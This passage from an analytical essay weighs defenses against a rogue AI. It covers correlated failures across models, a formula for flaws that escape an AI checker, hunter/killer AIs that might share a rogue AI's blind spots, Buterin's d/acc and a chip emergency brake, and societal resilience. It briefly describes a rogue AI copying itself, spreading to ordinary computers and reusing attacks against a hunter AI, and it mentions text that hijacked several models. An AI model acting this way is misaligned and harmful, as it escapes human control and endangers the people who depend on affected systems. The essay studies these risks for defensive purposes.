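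Other results show that models' failures overlap only partly, and that the amount of overlap depends on which models are chosen. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers together. If two models' answers share many patterns, the combined file is smaller. After a correction for which characters each model tended to use, the least similar pairs had a shared-failure score of 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Both scores are above zero, the level expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models works better.

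Results for code are mixed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that different AI agents had written for the same task. The researchers could calculate a correlation between failures for 158 pairs of programs from different agents. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed in exactly the same cases, but 50 pairs showed no positive correlation.

The most optimistic interpretation comes from *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which gave five models 500 calculation problems. The correlations between their results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, and the paper concludes that combining models could make a system more reliable. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues, since models that share only some errors can still correct some of the others. None of these studies found that models generally fail independently.

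Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why even a moderate overlap can matter when one AI writes software and another checks it:

chance a flaw escapes = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both systems do badly in the same situations. Suppose each has an average error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of the code contains a flaw that the checker misses. If instead each has an error rate of 2.5% on the easiest 80% of tasks and 40% on the hardest 20%, the averages are still 10%, but the checker misses a flaw in 3.25% of the code, more than three times as much.

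Ghanem suspects that AI systems that build, defend and attack software share blind spots when they come from similar training data or models, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured it across all three roles. Rule-based analysis tools and formal proofs could provide an independent check for the flaws they cover. Buying from a second vendor may help less, because many vendors train on the same public code.

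If a hunter/killer AI came from the same family as the rogue AI, both might have the same flaws from training. The rogue AI could also look for attacks that worked on itself and try them on the hunter. In the Friendly Fire experiment, text developed against one model hijacked three others unchanged. Defenders could likewise test attacks on a copy of the rogue model, so similarity would not always favor the rogue AI. None of these studies set one AI against another, and shared mistakes on exam questions are weak evidence about how such a fight would go.

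### Defenses that do not concentrate power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid giving anyone such powers. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposes "d/acc," in which the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization or democracy. He favors technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that don't require first deciding who should be in charge. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow pandemics, formally verified software, and online fact-checking that requires agreement between users who usually disagree. Repairing software flaws also fits this description.

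There is more evidence for this kind of defense than for hunter/killer AI. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Better-protected computers would give a rogue AI fewer places to spread, though the competition did not test that.

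Buterin also considers an emergency brake in his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the signers could not spare their allies or single out an opponent. He would turn to this only if legal liability proved too weak. The brake would limit abuse better than an off switch for individual chips, but it would also stop the defenders' chips and would not stop a rogue AI that had moved to ordinary computers.

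Bostrom and Buterin disagree mainly about how often defense can succeed without central control. If ordinary protections can limit most attacks, there is little reason to accept the danger of universal surveillance. Bostrom's argument is stronger if one small group could cause irreversible disaster, because a defense that works almost everywhere may still fail. Nobody knows which case will apply to future technologies.

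Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more emphasis on limiting damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defense. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related case for putting resilience and risk management at the center of national AI strategy.

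Resilience reduces the harm from a failure whatever its cause, an advantage that the break-even formula leaves out. A hospital that can work from paper records for three days will lose less in a rogue AI attack, a faulty security update or a deliberate internet shutdown. Backups and spare equipment cost money, and backup systems can have their own flaws, but they don't require giving anyone control over other people's computers. Preparation would also make Vermeer's drastic options less destructive, since much of the harm from a shutdown comes from losing services that cannot run without the internet.

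The case for relying mainly on resilience is weaker if AI abilities grow much faster than institutions can adapt. Paper records and backups help people get through a temporary emergency, but they do not remove an AI that keeps copying itself.
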